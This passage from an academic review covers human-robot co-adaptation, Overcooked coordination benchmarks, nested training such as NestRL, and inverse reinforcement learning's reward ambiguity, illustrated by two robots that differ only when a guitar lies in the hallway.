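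Of the people who adapted at the table and then refused to in the hallway, 29 per cent said they were already on the correct side, because people should walk on the right. No such convention applies to turning a table. The robot's reward did not account for this convention, and its model would have classed someone who followed it as stubborn.

### Is adaptability a trait?

The third row of the table suggests that the hallway result doesn't simply reflect some people being more stubborn than others, although one participant did describe a habit of this kind: "I tend to stick with my initial choices". If α were a fixed trait and turning the table merely sorted people into more and less adaptable groups, the two groups together should give way about as often as the 65 newcomers, who had never met the robot and of whom 48 per cent gave way. Only 21 per cent of the refusers did so, which means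 that about 67 per cent of the adapters would have to. The actual figure was 50 per cent, almost the same as for the newcomers.

So having adapted once barely predicted what a person would do later, but people who had refused once were much more likely to refuse again. This would be expected if the refusers had learned that the robot gives in, which the adapters had never seen it do. However, the groups are small and the newcomers were a separate sample, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

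A person's expectations can change their behaviour even if their preferences stay the same. In an invented example, someone gains 3 points from getting their own way and loses 1 each time a push fails. They are deciding whether to push once more before switching. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot will yield, another push is worth

0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2,

so they switch. After they have seen the robot yield, they put the chance at 80 per cent. Another push is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and they hold out. The robot would estimate a high α on the first occasion and a low one on the second, and would be wrong to conclude that it had met a more stubborn person.

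Nikolaidis and colleagues similarly propose that people become less adaptable as they come to believe the robot will adapt, but they don't test this. The idea fits well with the repeated merges with a simulated self-driving car, in which drivers increasingly pushed ahead of the accommodating version. It also fits the online and in-person studies in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, where robots that relied on a fixed model of people failed to keep influencing them.

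Some of this change happens when the person and the robot are not in conflict over who should adapt. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) found that the way people pull on an object can change over repeated handovers. A robot that lets go at a fixed pulling force may therefore suit someone at first but not later, so the study recommends that robots adjust their grip during the interaction.

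This evidence suggests that α describes how a person responds to a particular robot in a particular setting. People may well differ in how readily they adapt, but these experiments can't separate that from what they learned from the robot. A designer could still use α within a single task, as the original model does, but it would be a mistake to store it as a fact about the person.

### Learning together over eight rounds

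Researchers use several words for partners changing together, often interchangeably. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) proposed definitions in *Becoming Team Members* that distinguish these words partly by how long a change takes and whether it lasts.

| Term | Time it takes | Whether the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Co-adaptation | Seconds to hours | Not necessarily, and probably not in a new setting |
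| Co-learning | Hours to weeks | Yes, and possibly in a new setting |
| Co-evolution | Weeks to years | Perhaps for a while, but it may keep changing |

By these definitions, everything that happened at the table was co-adaptation. Van Zoelen and colleagues think co-adaptation becomes co-learning when partners also talk about what has changed, so that both are aware of it and can use it again. HERB and its partners had no such conversation at the table. By the hallway task, some people had learned that HERB gives in, but HERB had no record of what they had learned.

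Their experiment studied the first stage, before any such talk. Twenty-four people each worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks on a screen. The person could lift only small rocks but could see which ones would fall. The robot could lift and break large rocks but did not know that doing so might drop others on the victim. It learned by trial and error which of three routines to use at each stage: picking up everything, a more passive routine for large rocks, or breaking rocks. The researchers set its reward, which penalised slow work and extra harm to the victim but included nothing about the partner.

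Each pair did one level five times and then a harder one three times. The robot spent the first three rounds trying each routine in turn, so it had only two rounds to use what it had learned before the level changed. People's ratings of how fluently the team worked fell when the robot began trying unfamiliar routines, recovered in the fourth round, and fell again at the new level, where the old approach often failed. The ratings were rising again by the last round, though not significantly.

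Of the 21 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify alongside the robot's, eight never adapted to the robot. Six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it. The other seven learned that they could get it to lift or break a rock by waiting on top of it. With these seven, the robot came to favour those two routines earlier, in the first level. Van Zoelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the person's learning influenced the robot's. That is plausible, but they sorted people into groups by hand afterwards and did no statistical test. The robot's behaviour could also have influenced what the person learned, because a person can only discover a trick that the robot is using at the time.

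The pairs did not clearly converge on one way of working within the eight rounds. The researchers conclude that when the task keeps changing, a robot should learn short, reusable patterns of interaction rather than aim for convergence. They catalogued 23 such patterns, including preventing damage that a partner is about to cause and waiting for a partner to start. Five were stable ways of working, and 18 were sudden changes, often set off by a surprise.

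Some adaptation is gradual. In a companion study, *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) had 18 people cross a field while holding a robot on a leash. The robot knew where bonus objects were hidden, and the person could see the route to the goal. The team lost a point every second and gained ten for each object, so leading was better at some times and following at others. From videos of people pulling the leash or letting it go slack, the researchers identified gradual adaptations and active negotiations as well as sudden switches. A model in which people either switch modes or don't would not capture the gradual adaptations.

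### Remembering a person between rounds

Factory work repeats, which gives a robot the chance to plan each round using what it learned in the previous ones. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a system that learns two things about a person: how long they take over each job, and where their body is while they do it. Before each round, it looks for the plan that minimises

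time + γ × closeness + λ × repetition.

The closeness term penalises robot movements likely to come near the person, and the designer chooses γ, which sets the size of that penalty. The repetition term penalises giving the same jobs to the same partner every time, so that the robot sees the person do a variety of jobs. In simulation, the researchers set λ to zero halfway through, after the robot had had a chance to learn.

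In the test task, the person loosens a vice and then secures a workpiece in it, while the robot mixes paint from a left and a right tray. If the person secures the workpiece with their left hand, the robot should already have finished with the left tray. The robot has to choose which tray to use first before it can see which hand the person uses, so it needs to remember the hand from earlier rounds. When the researchers set γ very high, the robot at first stood still while the person secured the workpiece. Once it knew which hand to expect, it could work without stopping.

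Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four systems, which learned about movement, timing, both or neither. Between the first round and the last three, learning about movement significantly reduced the closeness cost (p < 0.001), and learning about timing reduced the time cost (p < 0.005). People preferred the systems that learned about their movements, and agreed less that the robot got in their way when they worked with those systems.

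This is good evidence that a robot can improve over several rounds with the same person. However, Cuellar and colleagues had trained all the participants beforehand until they performed consistently, telling half to use their left hand and half their right, and half to brush quickly and half slowly. This training removed most of the change in behavior that makes long-term adaptation difficult. They acknowledge that their system assumes people behave consistently, and that tiredness or a reaction to the robot could break that assumption. They suggest that the robot could detect such a shift and ask about it. They also kept γ the same for everyone, although some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by.

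### From one day to the next

A household robot also has to cope with new people and new rooms. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that keeps a record of previous days and decides at each step whether to help or ask a question first. The question can be about the person's general intention or the specific help they need. Each day had 12 hourly steps from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Across days, the tests kept the person and the home the same, changed one of them, or changed both.

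The versions that asked questions generally inferred people's intentions and needs better than those that never did. Their inferences about intentions also stayed more accurate when the person or the home changed. A likely reason is that a record of one person's habits is a poor guide to someone else's, and asking can supply the missing information. The best versions asked more when they were uncertain and less as they built up useful history.

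He and colleagues also scored how efficiently the robot asked questions, dividing its accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. This score can favour a less accurate robot that asks fewer questions. A robot that is right 80 per cent of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.8/1.5 = 0.53, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time and never asks scores 0.6. Whether asking fewer questions justifies the lower accuracy depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

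A bigger limitation is that the robot was tested only with ten simulated characters, who had set traits and daily routines, in five simulated homes. The tests show that a robot can use a record that spans several days, but not how real people would change after a week of its questions, or whether they would start leaving it to guess which jobs need doing.

### How much long-term evidence is there?

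Two reviews found very little evidence on whether adaptation lasts. Kumar and colleagues examined 77 reports on people and machines learning together, published before January 2024. Fifteen had fewer than ten participants, and 23 had none. Studies up to 2019 averaged about 20 participants, and later ones averaged 32. Most were laboratory experiments, though one placed a social robot with families at home for a month. The review calls for longer studies.

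In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on people working with AI, including robots. In 23 of them, neither the person nor the AI adapted. The person adapted to the AI in 12, the AI adapted to the person in eight, and both adapted in seven. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode.

Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, classed 84 per cent of the papers they assessed as two-way adaptation, probably mainly because they searched for terms such as "mutual adaptation" and "co-learning" and so mostly found papers that claimed to study it. Moghaddam and Alipour searched more broadly, but they aimed to cover every kind of mechanism rather than draw a representative sample. Seven in 50 is therefore not an estimate of how common mutual adaptation is in the field. The 11 in 50 is more worrying, because a study that observes one episode can't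 show whether any adaptation lasted.

Longer studies would also have to check whether the lasting changes are good. Moghaddam and Alipour give the example of a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. The worker may have learned how the robot usually behaves or may have stopped paying attention, and the two look the same until the robot does something unusual.

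## Can robots learn to adapt without a hand-written model of people?

In most of the work described so far, a designer decided in advance how people behave. A program can instead practise with many simulated partners until it copes with all of them, in the hope that it will then cope with people. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, a program that controls one player) tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward.

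This learning can take billions of steps, so researchers do it in simulation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, a simplified version of the soup-making game *Overcooked*. Each soup takes three onions, and both cooks receive the same 20 points when either delivers it. The researchers chose to reward only delivered soup.

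In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and observe that household robots that help with chores are still science fiction. All the experiments below took place in games. A cook in Overcooked can't drop a plate, get tired or walk into a robot's arm, so it is unclear how well the same training would work on a physical robot.

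### Why agents trained together form private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, the easiest partner to find. Suppose two agents practise turning a table and earn a point whenever they push the same way.

| | Partner pushes clockwise | Partner pushes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes clockwise | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pushes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 |

At first, each agent pushes clockwise about half the time. If by chance each does so on 52 per cent of attempts, clockwise earns 0.52 points on average and anticlockwise 0.48. Training then makes both agents push clockwise more often, which widens the gap, until they always push clockwise and always earn the point. Another pair that starts at 48 per cent will end up always pushing anticlockwise and will also earn the point every time. If the two pairs then swap partners, everyone scores zero because the new partners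 push in opposite directions.

Researchers call this test cross-play. Over many training runs, about half the pairs would settle on each direction, so two agents from different pairs would average 0.5. Training doesn't expose this problem because each agent's only partner always chooses the same direction.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. In other-play, the training program shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each partner, so a habit such as always picking the third lever no longer helps them score. The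 agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that an unfamiliar partner could also single out.

Other-play can't help the carriers agree on which way to turn the table if clockwise and anticlockwise are the only options, since neither stands out. If they could also tip the table on its side for 0.9 points, other-play would lead them to do that. The designer has to specify which options are interchangeable, which is easy for levers but harder for a kitchen.

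### Early failures with people

Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argued that cooperation is different. An agent gains when an opponent makes an unexpected mistake, but when it cooks with a partner, it may be left waiting for a soup that never arrives because the partner did something unexpected.

In one study, researchers recorded about 16 games of people playing together in each of five virtual kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then trained three kinds of agent: one partnered with this imitation, one with copies of itself, and one with a population of other agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than both of the others. It had a clear lead in three kitchens and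 scored about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents behaved much like the pairs with the table. They expected traffic to go round in one direction and kept colliding with anyone who went the other way until that person gave way. The agent trained with the imitation could lead or follow. However, the imitation never learned during a game, so the agent had no experience of people who do. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones because the real people learned the agents' habits, which earned their teams some of their points.

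Even the agents trained on human data were brittle. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), if a person leaves plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, the 2019 agents may stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion.

### Training with more varied partners

Recording people for training data is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues avoided this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) by training an agent with many self-play agents from separate training runs and with copies of those agents saved earlier in training. Agents from separate runs follow different conventions, and the early copies stand in for clumsy partners. People in the study preferred this agent to the alternatives.

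Separate runs can still produce similar partners, so *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one to score higher than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). The ordinary self-play convention fitted best in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered, so people were not all following one convention that the agent could have copied.

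All these partners want to maximise the game's score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. An agent trained by the 2021 method spoils this person's soup, because no partner in its training would have chosen tomatoes. To prepare an agent for people with different preferences, the designer has to vary the partners' preferences as well as their conventions.

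Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent, CECP, trained in randomly generated kitchens with six self-play agents and earlier copies of those agents. It also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which is hard without predicting the partner. Afterwards, 73 people played a short game with CECP and with each of five other agents, in random order, in two kitchens new to CECP. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

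Zhang and colleagues could partly infer a partner's skill from CECP's internal state, and CECP's behaviour changed with that skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained one, it was more likely to use the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. But the researchers found that CECP tracked broad skill rather than what a particular partner intended.

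Variety among training partners is probably not the main reason for CECP's success. The researchers measured how differently a population's members act in the same situation, and CECP's partners scored 0.30 on average, the lowest of the four populations compared. The deliberately incompatible partners scored 0.43, but the agent trained with them did worse with people. The methods differ in other ways, but these results suggest that varying the kitchens and predicting the next moment mattered more.

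### Does a high score show cooperation?

In many Overcooked kitchens, one cook can make soup while the other stands still. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted how often one player's action made the other's possible. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up, the two actions are interdependent. They are constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just been passing it back and forth.

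The researchers recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four kinds of agent trained with varied partners. In one kitchen, a barrier prevented either player from making soup alone. In the other, each player could work alone, but passing onions across a counter was quicker than carrying them round.

| | Cooperation required | Cooperation optional |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive interdependencies per game | 7–12 | 1–2 |
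| Correlation between these and the score | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| People's attempts to cooperate that the agent ignored | 37–41% | 70–98% |

CECP earned part of its high score with people in the optional kitchen, where a team's score is a poor guide to how well its members cooperated.

The figures for ignored attempts may make the agents look worse than they are. The measure counts an onion on the counter as an invitation, but a person may put one down just to free their hands. An agent may also have good reason to ignore an invitation if it is already carrying something. Tests with a scripted partner give clearer evidence, because that partner always put onions on the counter for the agent to use. The agents ignored at least 76 per cent of its attempts, and two of the four ignored them all.

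Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more and delivered about as much soup as before. The researchers see this as an improvement, but a person may have no reason to want extra cooperation that doesn't produce more soup.

### When no learning method is guaranteed to work

Learning to cooperate is harder when partners change in response to the agent. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee good cooperation with every such partner, even if all the partners are forgiving.

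In this setting, a learner and a partner repeat the same simple game forever. The learner knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Its regret is the difference between its long-run average payoff and the average it would have earned by choosing the best single action from the start. The partner is forgiving, meaning that whatever has happened so far, if the learner commits to an action for good, it will eventually earn the same average as if it had chosen that action from the start.

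Loftin and Oliehoek's proof uses a game with N actions, for example ten, that gives 1 point when both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any learning method, they construct a partner that makes it fail.

- Suppose the learner eventually settles on one action. The partner acts at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From the learning method, the partner's designer can work out which action it is least likely to settle on, with a probability of at most one in ten. Only that action will bring the partner into line. The learner has probably settled on another one, and earns 0.1 a round instead of 1.
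- Suppose the learner never stops exploring. The partner predicts how long it will stick with its current action, behaves randomly for at least that long and would match it only afterwards. The learner keeps giving up too soon, although any action would have worked if it had persisted.

A learner might decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring, but one of these two partners will still defeat it often enough. For three or more actions, the guaranteed regret is at least

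½ × ((N − 2)/N)²,

less an amount that the partner's designer can make as small as they like. This comes to about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. For two actions it is zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a table that can only turn clockwise or anticlockwise.

The partner in the proof knows the learning method and times its behaviour to defeat it. A person helping a robot carry a table would not do this. To defeat learners that mix settling and exploring, the partner may even need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could cope with every computable partner. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but a robot could still do well with the partners it is likely to meet.

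Some ordinary behaviour causes a milder version of the problem. For example, a person might always push the way the robot has pushed most often. After 1,000 clockwise pushes, the robot would need to make more than 1,000 anticlockwise ones before this person switched, and a robot that gave up after 50 would wrongly conclude that they never adapt. A person who remembers only the last three pushes would respond almost immediately. The model by Nikolaidis and colleagues assumes that people have this kind of limited memory, which makes learning much easier.

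Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt for a reason. One version of this assumption is a cognitive hierarchy, in which level-0 partners follow fixed strategies, level-1 partners adapt to those strategies, and higher-level partners reason about others who adapt.

### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turned such a hierarchy into a training method. In its version of Overcooked, two cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter and have 40 steps to make one of three salads. Every salad needs an ingredient from each side, so neither cook can succeed alone and the score is a fair measure of coordination. The cooks can't talk, but they play five episodes in a row, so they can learn about each other.

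The training has three levels.

1. The researchers write three level-0 cooks. Each always makes its own salad and ignores its partner.
2. Level-1 agents train with the level-0 cooks, without knowing which one they have. They learn to watch what the partner is making and join in.
3. A level-2 agent trains with ten level-1 agents, whose policies no longer change. These partners react to it, so it has to learn how its own actions affect what they do next.

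The level-2 agent thus learns to deal with a partner who is trying to predict its actions. The formal model is an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, whose hidden state includes the partner's own beliefs about the robot. Calculating exact beliefs about beliefs would take far too long, so NestRL uses a recurrent neural network to keep a running summary of the interaction, and the policy acts on this summary. The designer doesn't specify a number such as α or a rule for switching. The method still depends on a hand-written model at the lowest level, though, because the level-0 cooks determine which kinds of behaviour the agents above them learn to expect.

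Freezing the lower level is meant to stop private conventions from forming. If two agents learn together, one might start tapping the counter twice before making the carrot salad, and the other might learn to treat this as a signal. A frozen partner can't learn what the taps mean, so the taps bring no reward and the learner has no reason to keep making them.

*NestRL* includes a theorem to this effect. It defines a signalling convention as a joint solution that depends on an arbitrary behaviour irrelevant to the task and is incompatible with every other solution. No agent at any level will learn one under three assumptions:

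- The level-0 policies contain no signalling conventions.
- Each learner finds the best possible policy for a set of at least two lower-level partners, and a single policy exists that is optimal with all of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

The proof works upwards from level 0. By the second assumption, a level-1 agent forms a successful team with every level-0 cook. If its policy relied on a signalling convention, it could succeed only with a partner that followed the same convention. No level-0 cook follows one, so the level-1 policy can't rely on one either. The same argument then applies to each higher level in turn.

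The definition and the second assumption already contain most of the theorem's conclusion. A policy that works perfectly with several different partners can hardly work with only one. The second assumption is hard to meet, because an agent usually loses some time finding out which partner it has. NestRL's own agent succeeded with its training partners about 95 per cent of the time, so the theorem describes an ideal that real training only approaches. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the method works.

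### Results with new partners and with people

For comparison, the researchers trained nine pairs of agents together in the ordinary way. Every pair succeeded 100 per cent of the time, but agents matched with partners from other pairs succeeded only 18.75 per cent of the time. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. If the choice of salad were the only obstacle and all three salads were equally common, agents from different pairs would have succeeded about a third of the time, so the pairs had probably formed other habits that new partners did not share.

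Agents with nested training lost between 5 and 28 percentage points with new partners. Their test was also easier, because their new partners were level-1 agents that had learned to follow, while the co-trained agents were paired with other co-trained agents that had fixed habits of their own.

The researchers then applied nested training to five existing methods for adapting to partners. The table shows how often each succeeded with new level-1 partners.

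| Method | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, which tries to identify its partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist, which has memory but no separate partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM, which predicts what its partner sees and does | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX, which is LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI, the method from the air-hockey experiment | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |

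All six improved, so the benefit doesn't depend on NestRL's network, which was not the best. Some improvement was to be expected, since nested training uses the same kind of partner as the test.

The study with people is more informative because none of the agents had trained with a person. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest existing method under its original training. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Deliveries increased over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed about level with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = 0.008). People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, against 2.56 for PACE).

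This is good evidence that NestRL's agent works better with people than an agent trained only with fixed partners. Biswas and colleagues did not test PACE with people after nested training, so we can't separate the effect of the training from that of the network. A score of 4.42 is only just above the middle of the scale.

### Leading, waiting and probing

The level-1 agents learned to wait. In 85.5 per cent of episodes, they committed to a salad only after their level-0 partner had. If both agents wait, neither commits to a salad. The level-2 agent learned to break this deadlock by choosing first, which it did in 79.6 per cent of episodes. When it led, the partner's first ingredient matched its salad 84 per cent of the time. Agents with their original training chose first in fewer than half of episodes. The researchers compare these behaviours to the patterns that van Zoelen and colleagues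 found in human-robot teams.

However, leading may not explain the level-2 agent's success. The agent succeeded in 88.7 per cent of episodes when it chose first and 83.1 per cent when it followed, and the difference was not significant.

In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent was not told which. NestRL succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the other methods with their original training. The agent learned to probe its partner by picking up an ingredient and holding it. The partner typically responded after 12 steps if it could use the ingredient, and after 29 if it could not.

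Probing rarely led to success in an episode that had started badly. When the agent picked up an ingredient its partner couldn't use, it switched to a suitable one 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those episodes then succeeded. But its first ingredient was suitable in 87 per cent of episodes. An agent that guessed among the three kinds of partner in the first of five episodes, and remembered the answer for the other four, would be right equally often ((1/3 + 4)/5, or 87 per cent). Probing therefore probably helped mainly in later episodes.

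An agent trained with a related method, *ConventionPlay* (2026), learned to behave much like the robot that pushes the table clockwise and then gives in. It heads for the most valuable goal, gives way if its partner is fixed, and persists if the partner adapts. It trains with both fixed and adaptive partners, whereas NestRL's final agent trains only with adaptive ones. The tests reported so far use only small sets of conventions.

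*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes agents that learn to steer simulated teams of two or three. They beat a method based on varied partners by about 17 per cent in a kitchen where the first reward comes only after many steps. In an easier kitchen, plain self-play scored slightly higher. These tests did not include unfamiliar kinds of partner.

All three salads in the main NestRL game are worth the same, so the agent can take the lead without making the team worse off. In real kitchens, people often care what they eat. The agent would be unable to distinguish someone who avoids carrots because of an allergy from someone who can't reach them. The researchers plan to study partners with private goals next.

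### Language models as partners

A language model has already learned a great deal about people and kitchens, so it might not need this training. In the NestRL study, GPT-6.1 chose actions such as "chop" or "wait" while ordinary software handled the movements. It succeeded every time with fixed partners. With adaptive partners who could make any salad, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for NestRL.

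With partners who could make only some of the salads, GPT-6.1's success rate fell to 33 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for NestRL. Its rate rose from 16 per cent in the first episode to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it was learning about its partners, but slowly. The researchers did not test GPT-6.1 with people.

Language models can also invent private conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can give up 5 points to show the second player the animal, which guarantees a total of 5, or signal by switching a lamp on or off, which loses no points. But the players have never agreed on what the lamp means. If the second player is equally likely to read it either way and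 always guesses, signalling earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points.

Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit lamp as naturally meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning "dog". Telling models that their partner was a copy of themselves made things worse, and GPT-5.2 went from showing the animal about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. More capable models were not reliably better, and two small ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played the original game correctly.

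The models did better when Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. With these, they consistently took the certain 5 points. The principles can be general, and a program can write them automatically, but both partners need to have them, and a person who walks into the kitchen will not have read them.

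## What does agreement on a task show about shared values?

If the NestRL agent later cooked alone for a partner who had avoided carrots because of an allergy, nothing it had learned from playing with that partner would lead it to leave the carrots out.

People who work with a robot have the same problem, because they see what it does during the task but have to guess what it would do elsewhere.

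### Five kinds of agreement

Partners who "agree" may share any of five things.

| What the partners share | Example for two people carrying a table | How researchers have measured it between people and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Each knows which way the other will push | The robot's uncertainty about the person's next action |
| A plan | Both turn the table clockwise | The match between the robot's policy and the actions the person wants; how many people adopt the robot's direction |
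| A goal | Both want the table in the next room | How often the robot picks the right goal; a survey question about "mutually agreed upon goals" |
| Reasons for the goal | Both want a guest to have somewhere to eat | Comments and interviews; people's own labels for why they acted |
| Values outside the task | Both would stop if a child ran into the hallway | Not measured in any of the experiments described so far |

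Predicting a partner's actions, sharing a plan with them and sharing their values are different things, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. You can predict a stubborn partner perfectly and still have no plan in common, and two people with the same values may push a table in opposite directions.

Most teaming measures assess only whether teammates share a plan. The people who ended up turning the table HERB's way had the same plan as the robot, but nobody had told them the reason for it, which was the position of HERB's sensor. The hallway follow-up added a second task and found that behaviour at the table only weakly predicted behaviour in the hallway. It tested whether people would give way again and did not examine the robot's objectives.

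### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic condition in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π after that. A reward function makes π optimal if

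Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state *s* and every action *a*.

Any given policy is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is one, because every policy is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. And if a policy is optimal under two reward functions, it is also optimal under their sum, because the Q-values for a fixed policy add up. So if one route is both the fastest and the least damaging, it is also the best route for a robot that minimises time plus damage, however heavily damage counts.

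Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can attach any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s′*. The added terms cancel along the way, so every policy's total from a given starting point changes by the same amount. Two robots whose rewards differ only in this way have the same best policies in every hallway. A robot's owner should worry about ambiguity between rewards that agree in the situations people have seen but disagree in others.

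Observing a person in more varied environments can reduce the ambiguity about what they value. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch study someone who is noisily rational and whose behaviour the observer knows completely. They prove that the observer can't determine the person's reward from behaviour in one environment, but can determine it, up to an added constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) proves that ideal environments for learning a reward also exist when the learner acts alongside the person.

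These results are encouraging, but their assumptions are demanding. The reward must stay the same across environments, and the observer must know how the person's choices depend on it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that without some assumption about how choices depend on reward, any behaviour is compatible with any reward. A typical teaming experiment also uses only one environment, with one table and one door.

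### A guitar in the hallway

Suppose two robots can each carry a table to the next room, either along the hallway in 40 seconds or through the garden in 60. Both robots lose a point for every second, and the second robot also loses 100 points for every belonging it damages.

| | Time only | Time plus damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear hallway: take the hallway | −40 | −40 |
| Clear hallway: take the garden | −60 | −60 |
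| Guitar on the hallway floor: take the hallway | −40 | −140 |
| Guitar on the hallway floor: take the garden | −60 | −60 |

Both robots behave identically while the hallway is clear. Someone who worked with either of them would record the same idle times and the same match between plans, and would have no reason to trust one more than the other. If they started at even odds about which robot they had, they would still be at even odds after a thousand trips under Bayes' rule, because each trip is equally likely with both. The difference appears when someone leaves a guitar on the floor and the first robot drives over it to save 20 seconds.

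If a robot goes around the guitar, that shows only that it counts the damage as worse than a 20-second delay. A robot that put the damage at 25 points would pass this test, but it would crush the guitar if the garden route took 70 seconds.

A human partner can also hide the difference between the two robots' rewards. If the person holding the other end of the table refuses to walk over the guitar, the table can't move, so the first robot has to follow them through the garden and looks as careful as the second. The difference would show only when the first robot worked alone or with someone who hadn't noticed the guitar.

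The rewards in the experiments did not account for damage, though a competent designer might be expected to think of it. HERB's planner received points only for the two finished positions of the table, and the table-clearing robot's payoffs counted objects in bins. That was reasonable in a laboratory with nothing in the way, but it means that good teamwork with these robots was not evidence of how they would treat a guitar on the floor.

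### People also cooperate for different reasons

This also applies to people. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed rules such as driving on the right. Roughly, people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do the same if others do. Two drivers who pass each other safely have shown that neither wants a collision, but their other goals may differ, as when one is taking a child to hospital and the other is leaving a robbery.

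Michael Bratman's account of cooperation is more demanding. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), he requires each partner to intend that they do the job together, to respond to the other's intentions and actions, and to be willing to help the other play their part. The partners' detailed plans also have to mesh, which means they could do the job in some way that violates neither plan. For example, our plans don't mesh if I intend to paint our house red all over and you intend to paint it blue all over.

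People who agree on a task can have different reasons for doing it. In Bratman's example, two people paint a house together, one to change its colour and the other to get rid of the mildew. They can cooperate fully until someone discovers that the mildew washes off, and then only the one who wants a new colour has a reason to keep painting.

Bratman also describes two singers who both intend to sing a duet together, though neither would help if the other got lost. As long as nobody makes a mistake, an audience couldn't tell them from a pair who would help. He doesn't count this as shared cooperative activity, because that depends on what each singer would do if something went wrong. Similarly, the two robots differ in what they would do in a hallway neither has been in yet.

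Research on collaborative work suggests the same. Lindley and colleagues cite studies in which people cooperate around a shared document or tool while interpreting it differently. They argue that collaborators can even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

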